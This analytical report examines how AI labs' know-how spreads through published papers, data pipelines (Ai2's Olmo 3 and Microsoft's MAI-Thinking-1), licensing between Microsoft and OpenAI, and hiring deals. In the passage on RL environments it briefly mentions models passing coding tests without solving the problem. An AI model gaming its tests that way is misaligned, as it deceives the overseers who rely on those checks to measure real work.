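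DeepSeek also gave other labs a target by publishing its score of 47%. Yu and colleagues' model began near 0%, and without that target they might have considered 30% a success. They kept looking for faults because they knew the same base model could do much better.

Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which labs put real effort into something once another lab has shown it is possible. OpenAI revealed very little about o1's training when it announced the model in September 2024, but several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after the announcement. These intervals somewhat understate the followers' lag, since OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1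 is close to a guess.

Academics have managed something similar with far fewer resources. In November 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the company described its design only in outline. In July 2021 *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) presented RoseTTAFold, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy score at 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and its training compute at about half of AlphaFold 2's. The academics had come close in seven months, but the remaining ten-point gap may have been due to details they didn't have.

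Leakage also helps labs that are ahead, since the large American labs can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as anyone else. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called R1 "quite influential."

### What followers still spend on experiments

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Its main evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If they could copy what the leaders had learned, they could skip most of those experiments. Epoch AI adds that even a lab that understood a new model perfectly on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving its models.

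The spending figures don't separate experiments that rediscover a rival's methods from those that look for new ones, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. The leading labs also spend most of their compute on experiments, even though they have less to copy. The delay depends on what the follower has to retrain. A new base model may take months, but R1-Zero's RL took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1's took about 80 hours.

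Still, the DAPO results show why a follower can't avoid experiments. The table alone covers six versions of the training method, and it leaves out whatever the team tried without success. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of the base model, but that excludes its earlier trials on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but almost as well when it was 1. A rival that knew to use 1 could skip the search, but it would still have to check that the value suited its own model.

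## Data pipelines: what Olmo 3 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 disclose

A training corpus is no harder to copy than a list of RL settings, although it is much larger. Microsoft prepared 29.2 trillion distinct tokens of text for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it released in June 2026. At four bytes per token, they would fill 117 terabytes and cross a ten-gigabit link in about 26 hours. The receiving lab would have a collection that ends between mid-2025 and early 2026 and suits Microsoft's aims. It would also need the pipeline, and people who know why each threshold is where it is, to add newer pages, drop a source after a legal complaint, or train a model of a different size.

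Two labs have described their pipelines in unusual detail. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with nearly everything it used to make them, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olmo 3*. The technical report *MAI-Thinking-1*, from Microsoft AI, describes a larger pipeline, but Microsoft doesn't release the data or name all its suppliers.

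### What happens to a web page

Most pages never reach the model:

| Pages left after each step | Ai2 (Common Crawl) | Microsoft (its own crawl) |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 252.6 billion | About 1.2 trillion |
| First filters | 38.8 billion | 794 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 423 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 190 billion |
| Selection by quality | 3.15 billion | 4.6 billion |

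The columns are only roughly comparable. Ai2's first filters removed non-English text, while Microsoft kept other languages. Ai2's last figure covers the web pages in its finished mixture, but Microsoft's covers only general English pages because Microsoft handled science and code separately.

*Collection.* Ai2 started from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Microsoft also used Common Crawl, but most of its pages came from its own crawler. At this stage people decide which sites to include. Microsoft, for example, excludes sites on a US government list of piracy markets.

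Extraction software has to infer which parts of a web page's HTML are the text and which are menus and layout. Microsoft found that its usual tool often damaged equations and program code. For scientific pages it built another tool, in which a language model selects which sections to keep but cannot write any text. For Wikipedia, Microsoft trained on the raw markup, which is about three times as long as the cleaned text but gave better results.

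*Filtering.* Simple rules remove spam, adult content and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. Rules that work for ordinary prose often reject good scientific pages for containing so many numbers, so Microsoft wrote separate rules for those pages. Ai2 also had to decide which PDFs to exclude because of the personal information in them. A conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper was meant for the public. Ai2 used human annotators to work out which types of document to exclude, then had language models sort the files.

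*Removing copies.* Exact copies are easy to find, but comparing 423 billion pages pair by pair would take about 9 × 10²² comparisons. Both labs use a shortcut called MinHash. It treats each page as a set of short word sequences, and defines the similarity of two pages as

*J* = (sequences in both pages) / (sequences in either page)

The software scrambles every sequence into a number and keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *J*, so repeating this with different scramblings groups likely copies without comparing every pair. Microsoft's threshold is 0.8, which two pages of equal length reach if they share 89% of their sequences. With a lower threshold, the software would start to delete separate articles about the same thing.

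Microsoft also removes duplicates across datasets by ranking the datasets and keeping each duplicated document only in the highest-ranked one that contains it. Changing one dataset can therefore move documents out of another, even if nobody has added anything new. A lab that replaced one of Microsoft's sources could change several others without noticing, and then misjudge which source had helped.

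Ai2 trained a small classifier to score web pages for quality. Its good examples came from collections of chatbot conversations and from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and its bad examples were ordinary web text. The classifier therefore favours pages that resemble helpful answers, and a lab that had used textbooks as its good examples would have kept different pages. Microsoft scores pages for traits such as factual accuracy, reasoning and density of information, then discards the bottom 70% of English pages. Microsoft names the traits but doesn't disclose how much each one counts towards the score.

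*Removing test questions.* Leaked test questions may have inflated the scores of Alibaba's Qwen models, and both labs tried to keep such questions out of their training data. Microsoft excludes Hugging Face, where many test sets are stored, and removes every code change used in SWE-bench Verified. A lab still has to decide how closely a passage must match a question before it counts as a leak. Ai2 ran the first four rounds of tests on its second-stage training data without its new tool for removing test questions, which it added in the fifth.

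### What Ai2 gave away

Ai2 published the 5.9-trillion-token mixture for Olmo 3's first stage of training and the pool of over nine trillion tokens it drew the mixture from. It also released the data for later stages, intermediate checkpoints, logs, evaluation tools, and the data-processing and training code. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *OLMo* confirms that the base model's training data is available and documented. The published mixtures are reconstructions of what the model saw during training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-weight reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100s. That figure excludes the cost of developing the recipe on smaller models.

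Outsiders have mostly used Ai2's releases for research. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the documented training data of the earlier OLMo 2 to test whether anyone can tell which texts a model was trained on. The experiments showing that two OLMo 2 checkpoints with equal scores responded very differently to RL were also possible only because Ai2 had published those checkpoints. Ai2 lists other studies that traced the origins of a model's reasoning or found gaps in its medical knowledge.

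*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes something closer to a transfer. The researchers trained new models of up to 2.5 billion weights with OLMo 2's architecture and tokenizer, and drew on Ai2's data collections. They could use Ai2's files as they were, but still had to choose a mixture for their own purpose, which included 40% general web text and 12% Reddit.

Olmo has not caught up with the best closed models. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an improved version from December 2025, scored 78.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B scored 70.9% on that test but beat Olmo by ten points on GPQA, a set of science questions. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, and Microsoft describes it as competitive with Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's mid-tier models. The gap between Olmo and MAI-Thinking-1 reflects more than data quality, because Microsoft's model has about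 30 times as many weights and trained on five times as many tokens. A current independent comparison is hard to find. Artificial Analysis has no score for Olmo 3.1 Think on its latest index and lists no public API for it.

### Why a mixture doesn't travel well

A lab with hundreds of datasets has to decide how much of each to use. Microsoft chose this mixture for pre-training:

| Source | Distinct tokens | Tokens in training | Share | Average passes |
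|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 14.9% | 0.55 |
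| Other multilingual text | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, none of them from datasets written by language models, and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected. Ai2, by contrast, deliberately used a good deal of AI-written text for Olmo 3 in the stage after pre-training. Olmo 3's pre-training mixture was 76% web pages and only 7% code. Microsoft wanted a strong coding model, so a rival that wanted a general assistant would have little reason to copy the proportions in Microsoft's data.

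Even a rival with the same aims might need different percentages. If a source has *U* distinct tokens and makes up a share *w* of a run of *T* tokens, each token appears *wT*/*U* times on average. Repetition helps less each time and can eventually do harm, so Microsoft allowed at most eight passes over any dataset. It made 5.28 passes over its mathematics text. In a run of 60 trillion tokens, the same share would mean 10.6 passes, well over the limit. In a run as long as Olmo 3's, it would mean about one pass, and the rival could probably use a larger share.

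*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) shows this effect in an experiment. The researchers mixed texts about music into general training data and measured how well the model predicted music texts it had not seen. In runs of under 30 billion tokens, a 10% share of music worked best. The model was overfitting at that share by about 50 billion tokens, and at 200 billion the best share was between 2% and 5%.

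To choose a mixture, Microsoft defined a single score that combines the model's losses on many private texts. The score weights these losses by priority, because past a certain point a mixture that improves coding makes general knowledge worse. Microsoft then trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixtures would score well. It divided the datasets into about ten groups and alternated between adjusting the proportions within a group and adjusting the balance between groups. Finally, it trained models on the most promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute and kept the best mixture.

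This method assumes that the best mixture for small models is also best for large ones. Microsoft found an exception while developing an earlier model, when it compared a mixture that was about half code with one that had much more science. At a small scale, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on unseen scientific text, as intended. Microsoft then trained two models that each used 23 billion weights per token, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model was better at science at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through and finished ahead.

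Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources that contained many near-copies and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture, or about 2.4 trillion tokens, but only 0.3% of the other mixture. The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't report a run that changed only those two sources.

A reversal like this is possible whenever the mixture affects how fast a model improves. Suppose narrow data gives a loss of 1.10 + 0.10/*C*, where *C* is compute, and varied data gives 1.05 + 0.20/*C*. At *C* = 1 the narrow data is better, with a loss of 1.20 against 1.25. The two are equal at *C* = 2, and at *C* = 4 the varied data is better, with 1.10 against 1.125. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes some formulas that allow such reversals and others that rule them out. In the second kind, the mixture changes only the lowest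 loss a model can reach, so the best mixture is the same at every scale.

Other researchers have found that rankings hold well over smaller increases in scale. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixing method that Ai2 developed for Olmo 3. Mixtures ranked in nearly the same order on models with as few as 15 million weights as on models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89, compared with 0.73 for models with one million weights. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an eight-billion-weight model also worked on one with 16 billion, and beat hand-tuned proportions. But Chen and colleagues trained their larger models on 100 billion tokens, a two-hundredth of what Microsoft used in the runs where the ranking changed. Microsoft's later check, in which the best candidate stayed the best, also covered only a modest increase in compute.

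A lab that receives someone else's percentages should therefore treat them as a good first guess. The search method is more useful to it, and can be transferred. Ai2 released its mixing code, and Chen and colleagues showed how to update a mixture when datasets change, without repeating the full search. Over five updates, their method needed 74% fewer small training runs than a full search each time, and kept 95% of the benefit.

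### What stays with the owner

Some inputs to a pipeline depend on agreements or relationships that a copy of the files doesn't include. Microsoft gets books and journals partly through direct agreements with publishers, and builds a separate process for each provider to respect that provider's limits on use. The agreements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would let Microsoft pass the text on to another company. A thief could ignore the terms, but a company that acquired the data openly would probably have to negotiate its own agreements.

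Microsoft also used logs from users of the consumer version of its Copilot assistant who had not opted out, according to its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The logs provided prompts for reinforcement learning and helped train reward models. Another lab with a copy of the logs would have only past requests, while new ones would keep going to Microsoft. Microsoft has a similar advantage with its web crawler, Bingbot, because it also serves the Bing search engine. Sites that block Bingbot risk losing visitors from Bing, a risk they don't face when they block a new lab's crawler.

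Expert work is easier to buy, but a lab has to keep buying it. Microsoft judged its data mixtures partly on graduate-level physics problems that an outside vendor wrote for it, and if such problems leak, the lab must order more.

RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, need upkeep too. As ByteDance's experiments with R1's method showed, a question the model always gets right teaches it nothing, so a lab needs harder tasks as its model improves. A coding task includes a particular version of a program, along with its tests and supporting software. Someone has to repair the task when part of that software disappears, or when the model finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem.

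Suppliers can also leak what a lab knows. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were Google instruction manuals, marked confidential, for improving its chatbot Bard. Manuals like these spell out what a lab considers a good answer, which a copied dataset leaves unexplained. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing. The report didn't show that any rival had used the documents.

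### Rebuilding a pipeline from public parts

Open data and automation have made it much cheaper to start from scratch. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five small models with all their data and code. The smallest takes about a day to pre-train on a single machine with eight GPUs, and the largest, with 2.7 billion weights, takes about a week on 16 such machines. The largest roughly matched SmolLM3, a similarly sized open model, with less than half as many training tokens. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* described a research agent that learned entirely in simulated search environments. Software generated both the environments and the tasks. That should reduce upkeep, since the researchers own the whole environment and don't depend on a live search engine.

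Ai2 has also tested how well a team can rebuild someone else's dataset from a description. It wanted to use SwallowMath and SwallowCode, two sets of web pages and programs that other researchers had improved by having a language model rewrite them. SwallowMath carried licence restrictions because Meta's Llama models had done the rewriting. Ai2 followed the published methods with other software and called the results CraneMath and CraneCode. To compare the originals with the copies, it briefly trained a partly finished model on each and measured the gain:

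| Dataset | Test | Gain from the original | Gain from Ai2's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 16.0 points | 18.5 points |
| Mathematics | GSM8K (school word problems) | 24.5 points | 27.4 points |
| Code | HumanEval (short programs) | 10.3 points | 5.0 points |

The mathematics copy was at least as good as the original, but it had 5.6 billion tokens against the original's 3.6 billion. The code copy, CraneCode, gave half the gain of the original, although Ai2 followed the same two-stage method. When Ai2 used 12.5 billion tokens of CraneCode instead of five billion, the gain rose to 13.5 points. Ai2 could make up for whatever its version lacked, but it needed more data and compute.

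Public datasets are also older and smaller than what a large company can gather. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, and its web pages stop at the end of 2024. Its pool of code has 137 billion tokens, while Microsoft's has 7.4 trillion, 54 times as many. Much of the difference is because Microsoft includes the history of changes to programs and the discussions around them, as well as the finished files. Most of this material came from public GitHub repositories, so a rival that has read the report knows what to collect and can get much of it without Microsoft's help, though it can't get Copilot's logs or the publishers' books that way.

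## A legal right to almost everything: Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft built its own data pipeline and trained its own model even though it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The partnership began with a $1 billion investment in 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Over the following years, Microsoft gained the right to hold OpenAI's weights, run them, study the code and sell the results. If a lab's know-how were as easy to absorb as its chips, Microsoft should have been able to match OpenAI's models early on, but it released its first in-house reasoning model only in June 2026. The delay looks like strong evidence that know-how is hard to move, unless Microsoft had other reasons for it.

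### What the contract covers

The companies have revised their contract at least three times since the start of 2025, and have published summaries of the two most important changes. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced terms that divide its intellectual property (IP) in two. "Research IP" is the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems. Microsoft's right to it would last through 2030 or until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. Weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code are not research IP, and Microsoft kept its rights to them.

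| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, including models built after AGI | Licence through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential development methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Models for internal use or research only | Same as the methods | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft building AGI without OpenAI | Allowed, with limits on compute if it uses OpenAI's IP | Not mentioned |

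The October terms treat running and fine-tuning a model differently from building its successor. They exclude inference and fine-tuning code from research IP, but not the training data or the pre-training code. Unreleased models that OpenAI kept for its own use also count as research, so Microsoft had only the shorter-lasting right to them.

The AGI condition made that right hard to value. Willison, who traced the clause's history, describes an earlier version that tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A company planning a decade of research could not easily predict when either test would be met and its access would end.

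The April 2026 amendment may have ended the research right, or the right may still run to 2030. The April statement doesn't mention it. Microsoft announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032, which is how the October announcement described the longer of the two rights. The companies also removed one link to AGI, since OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, but it would be a guess to assume that they made the same change to the research right.

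### Reading the code, and asking about o1

In June 2024, *Microsoft's star AI chief peers into OpenAI's code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman was studying the secret algorithms behind OpenAI models such as GPT-4. Microsoft had recently hired Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, from the start-up Inflection to run its AI division. Albergotti's sources said that Microsoft's rights covered products OpenAI had launched, but not its most secret research. In practice, Microsoft often saw products long before their launch because the companies prepared them together.

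Some Microsoft engineers also needed to understand OpenAI's algorithms in detail to build the computers that trained them. So at least where the two companies' work overlapped, Microsoft had both files and something close to the long-term access to people that Whitley recommended.

Albergotti concluded from conversations at OpenAI that the company was not very worried, since whatever Suleyman read would soon be obsolete. That September OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, and Suleyman would have learned little about how to train one from GPT-4's code.

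The Information later reported that on a video call that autumn, Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked. He was annoyed that OpenAI had not given Microsoft documentation on how it got the model to think before answering. The account comes from one person on the call and two others who heard about it afterwards. All three were apparently Microsoft employees, so OpenAI's side is missing.

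This dispute is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. If OpenAI had the documents, the knowledge was already codified, and Microsoft lacked it only because OpenAI was unwilling to share it, which a clearer contract or a court could have resolved. If nobody had written the documents, the knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, and OpenAI's engineers could have written much of it down in a few weeks. The call would show that such know-how is hard to transfer only if the engineers had tried to explain o1 and failed.

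That is unlikely, at least for the basic method. DeepSeek had no access to OpenAI's code, yet it published a way to train a comparable model in January 2025, within months of the call. OpenAI also had a motive for secrecy. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's full reasoning from paying users.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI, Suleyman's division, released MAI-Thinking-1 almost 21 months after OpenAI announced o1. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pre-trained it on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. The division reports scores of 94.5% on AIME 2026, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending real software. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) says that the SWE-Bench Pro score is level with Claude Opus 4.6's, and that paid raters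 preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks.

These are good results for a mid-sized model, but that summer Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Microsoft also compared its base model with open ones by measuring how well each predicted private texts in four areas. Its model did better than Moonshot's Kimi K2 in all four. Despite Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, the model did slightly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses 1.4 times as many weights per token and comes from a Chinese lab with no such licence.

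Microsoft did not use another company's model as a teacher. It began RL from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the model had to learn it by trial and error, much as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did.

Microsoft AI took its reinforcement learning recipe largely from published papers, many of them Chinese. It started with DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and added ByteDance's equal weighting of tokens and separate upper and lower clipping limits. Like DeepSeek, it rewarded the model for keeping to one language, and it took its first prompt from DeepSeek's R1 paper.

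Even with those papers, Microsoft had to work to set the upper clipping limit. If the limit was too low, the model's answers became less varied, as ByteDance had found, but if it was too high, they became too random. Microsoft wrote a controller that raises or lowers the limit during training to keep the variety near a target. With Microsoft's settings, a token's probability can rise from 1% to between 2.5% and 5% in one round, compared with 1.28% with ByteDance's setting and 11% with the setting DeepSeek eventually disclosed for R1.

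These references don't prove that the licence contributed nothing, because a public report would leave out OpenAI's confidential methods even if Microsoft had used them. But they do describe a workable recipe that doesn't need the licence. For this part of the job, what leaked through papers seems to have been at least as useful to Microsoft as its contract.

### The "hill-climbing machine"

Microsoft AI considers the main asset to be the process that produced MAI-Thinking-1, which it calls a "hill-climbing machine". The machine consists of the data pipelines, training software, practice tasks, rewards, evaluations and safety tests. Researchers use these to try a change, measure whether it helps, and build on it if it does.

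Microsoft went through five generations of architecture this way. It estimates that the second generation would have needed 69% more computation than the fifth to reach the same loss. A rival that stole the finished weights would get the result of this work but not the means to continue it. This view also suits Microsoft, whose model was not the best on the market.

One of Microsoft's own techniques suggests that more of the value can be copied than the phrase implies. Early RL runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the weights had become unstable many steps before anyone could see it. Microsoft instead collected the model's successful solutions, fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on them, and resumed RL from there. Fine-tuning on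 about a million solutions was enough for the fresh checkpoint to match the model that had written them.

Microsoft also used this method, self-distillation, to carry progress over to each new base model. So although two models' weights can't usually be merged, much of what one model learned through RL can pass to the other as text. The same text would work for a rival, whatever its model's architecture or tokenizer. The rival would still need its own practice tasks and stable software to improve the model further. It would also need to know which solutions to keep, since Microsoft found that using solutions from a range of late checkpoints prepared a model better for more RL than using only those from the last checkpoint.

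### A borrowed tokenizer and a slower design

MAI-Thinking-1 uses OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Microsoft AI had seen somewhat better results from tokenizers it trained itself, but kept OpenAI's because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools and workflows. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much performance it gave up. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer, so Microsoft didn't need its licence from OpenAI to use it. The tokenizer presumably fitted those tools because Microsoft had spent years working with OpenAI's models. A new lab without them would have had less reason to accept a worse tokenizer.

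The choice had one advantage that Microsoft did not use. Because it had rights to OpenAI's weights, Microsoft could have trained a student model on the full output probabilities of an OpenAI model that used the same tokenizer, avoiding the vocabulary mismatch that most competitors would face.

The architecture shows path dependence in numbers. Microsoft compares designs by what it calls efficiency gain. It first trains a baseline design at several sizes and fits the curve

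*L* = *AC*^(−α) + *E*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the cost of training, and *A*, α and *E* are constants. If a new design reaches loss *L*′ at cost *C*′, the curve gives the cost at which the baseline would reach the same loss:

*C* = (*A* / (*L*′ − *E*))^(1/α)

The efficiency gain is *C*/*C*′, so a value above 1 favours the new design.

MAI-Thinking-1 alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers, each of which sends a token to 8 of 512 sub-networks. Microsoft tested this baseline against a more common layout with a mixture-of-experts in every layer and one sub-network that all tokens share. Measured in arithmetic operations, the common layout had an efficiency gain of 1.03, so the baseline would have needed 3% more operations to match it. Measured in training time on Microsoft's own system, the figure was 0.82, so the common layout took about 1.22 times as long (1/0.82) to reach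 the same loss. Microsoft's chips and software therefore carried out the common layout's operations about 20% more slowly than the baseline's (0.82/1.03 = 0.80).

The layout itself probably causes part of the difference, since more mixture-of-experts layers mean more traffic between chips. But Microsoft AI points out that established designs can look better than they are because engineers have spent longer speeding them up. DeepSeek and Moonshot use mixture-of-experts in nearly every layer and have tuned their software for it, so the other layout might do better in the same test on their systems. The 3% advantage is also small, and comes from models that use at most 2.6 billion weights per token.

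Other choices suit Microsoft's machines even more closely. During pre-training, each layer's 512 sub-networks are spread across 64 chips in one rack, eight to a chip, which keeps the heaviest traffic on the fast connections inside the rack. Microsoft also reduced one of the model's internal dimensions from 3,328 to 3,072 because DeepEP, a communication library released by DeepSeek, works only with multiples of 512. Another lab could run the finished weights on different machines, but it might have to reconsider all these numbers to train a successor efficiently.

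Even Microsoft lost efficiency when it changed the model's design. The fourth generation had 512 sub-networks per layer instead of 192, each doing smaller calculations. When engineers first ran it, the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that went into useful work fell from 22% to about 16%. Months-old optimisations no longer suited the model, and the engineers had to write new ones to raise the share to 20%. Microsoft doubled the number of chips at the same time, so the new design may not account for the whole drop.

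### Microsoft's position in December 2026

In July 2026 Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that Microsoft was using its own models for some product features instead of those of its partners OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described an Excel model as cheaper than GPT-5.6 and equal to it on the most common tasks. This is Microsoft's own measurement, and it doesn't show that the model matches GPT-5.6 in general. Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

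In October Microsoft AI (2026) announced that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, a much larger base model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 80 billion are used for each token. The training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If Microsoft used the chips as efficiently as before, this took roughly four times as much computation as training MAI-Thinking-1's base model.

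Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute. He said Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it had about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

Microsoft benefits from being able to make such a comparison. Most companies can't measure how well a rival's closed model predicts text, because the API doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. Microsoft's published comparison in June covered only open models for this reason. Access to OpenAI's models gave Microsoft a private target, just as DeepSeek's score gave ByteDance a public one. The remark about compute also suggests that Microsoft still knew something about OpenAI's training after the April amendment. But Microsoft had supplied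 much of OpenAI's computing power, so it may not have learned this through the research right.

Suleyman's public claim in November was more modest. OpenAI had proposed that labs report log-perplexity, which is a model's average loss per token on a test text. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its base models on OpenAI's test set. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports these results alongside OpenAI's own:

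| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| Best OpenAI result | About 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is the geometric mean, exp(−log-perplexity), if OpenAI used natural logarithms. Suleyman described MAI-Base-2 as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol and said their scores were directly comparable because both models use the same tokenizer. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, so Microsoft had come close to a model OpenAI released earlier in the year but not to its latest. The measure leaves out post-training, so a finished model built on MAI-Base-2 could be further ahead or behind than these figures suggest.

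### Other reasons Microsoft started from scratch

Until October 2025 the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft could still build some models, and in August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview. The model was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100s and ranked 13th for text on the public comparison site LMArena (Dataconomy, 2025). But Microsoft had less freedom than its access to OpenAI's technology suggests, and the ban covered more than a year of the 21 months between o1 and MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 about seven months after the companies lifted the ban, and finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 less than twelve months after.

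Microsoft also had little need for a competing model. It could put OpenAI's models in its own products and sell them to its cloud customers, and by October 2025 it owned about 27% of OpenAI. Albergotti argued in 2024 that it made no sense for Microsoft to spend tens of billions of dollars duplicating models it could already use. If Microsoft wasn't seriously trying to build a successor, its experience can't show how hard it is to build one.

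When Microsoft did try, it chose not to distil. Suleyman told Semafor that by distilling you have "stuffed your model full of somebody else's knowledge", and that the shortcut often leads to a dead end. Microsoft AI concedes in its technical report that imitation is faster, but argues that it makes a model harder to steer and less able to keep improving over a long RL run. This judgement is plausible, but the report includes no experiment that tests it by comparing a distilled version of MAI-Thinking-1 with the released one.

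There were commercial reasons too. Business customers may prefer a model whose training data Microsoft can account for. A model free of OpenAI's IP would also avoid the October agreement's limits on compute and any dispute when the licence ends in 2032. But Microsoft as a whole was not opposed to learning from OpenAI's models. In April 2025 Microsoft Research, a separate division, released Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-weight model it had fine-tuned on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini.

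Microsoft's decision to start again therefore doesn't count as a failed transfer, because Microsoft never publicly tried to build a frontier model with everything the contract allowed. Training "from scratch" means using no other model's weights or answers, but Microsoft's engineers could still use ideas they had picked up while building OpenAI's computers. Nobody outside the companies can tell those ideas apart from what the engineers would have worked out anyway.

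The right to the weights worked well, and Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers for years with OpenAI's help. The known dispute was over an explanation of how OpenAI had made one of the models. A licensee could try to prevent such a dispute by requiring documentation by a fixed date and a set number of hours with the developers, but no such term appears in either published summary.

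## Hiring the people: Inflection, Meta and the licence-and-hire deals

Mustafa Suleyman could ask OpenAI's staff about o1 because Microsoft had hired him in March 2024, along with most of the employees of his start-up, Inflection. Inflection had trained its own language models and used them to run Pi, a chatbot designed as a sympathetic companion. Microsoft paid to license Inflection's technology and offered its staff jobs without buying the company, an arrangement known as a licence-and-hire deal. If a lab's people hold its unwritten know-how, such deals should transfer it, and so should paying a rival's researchers to switch labs.

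### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Bloomberg reported that Microsoft would pay about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), then investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists both agreements, with the sums removed, and two others: Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend it, for a transition period, some of the engineers Microsoft had just hired.

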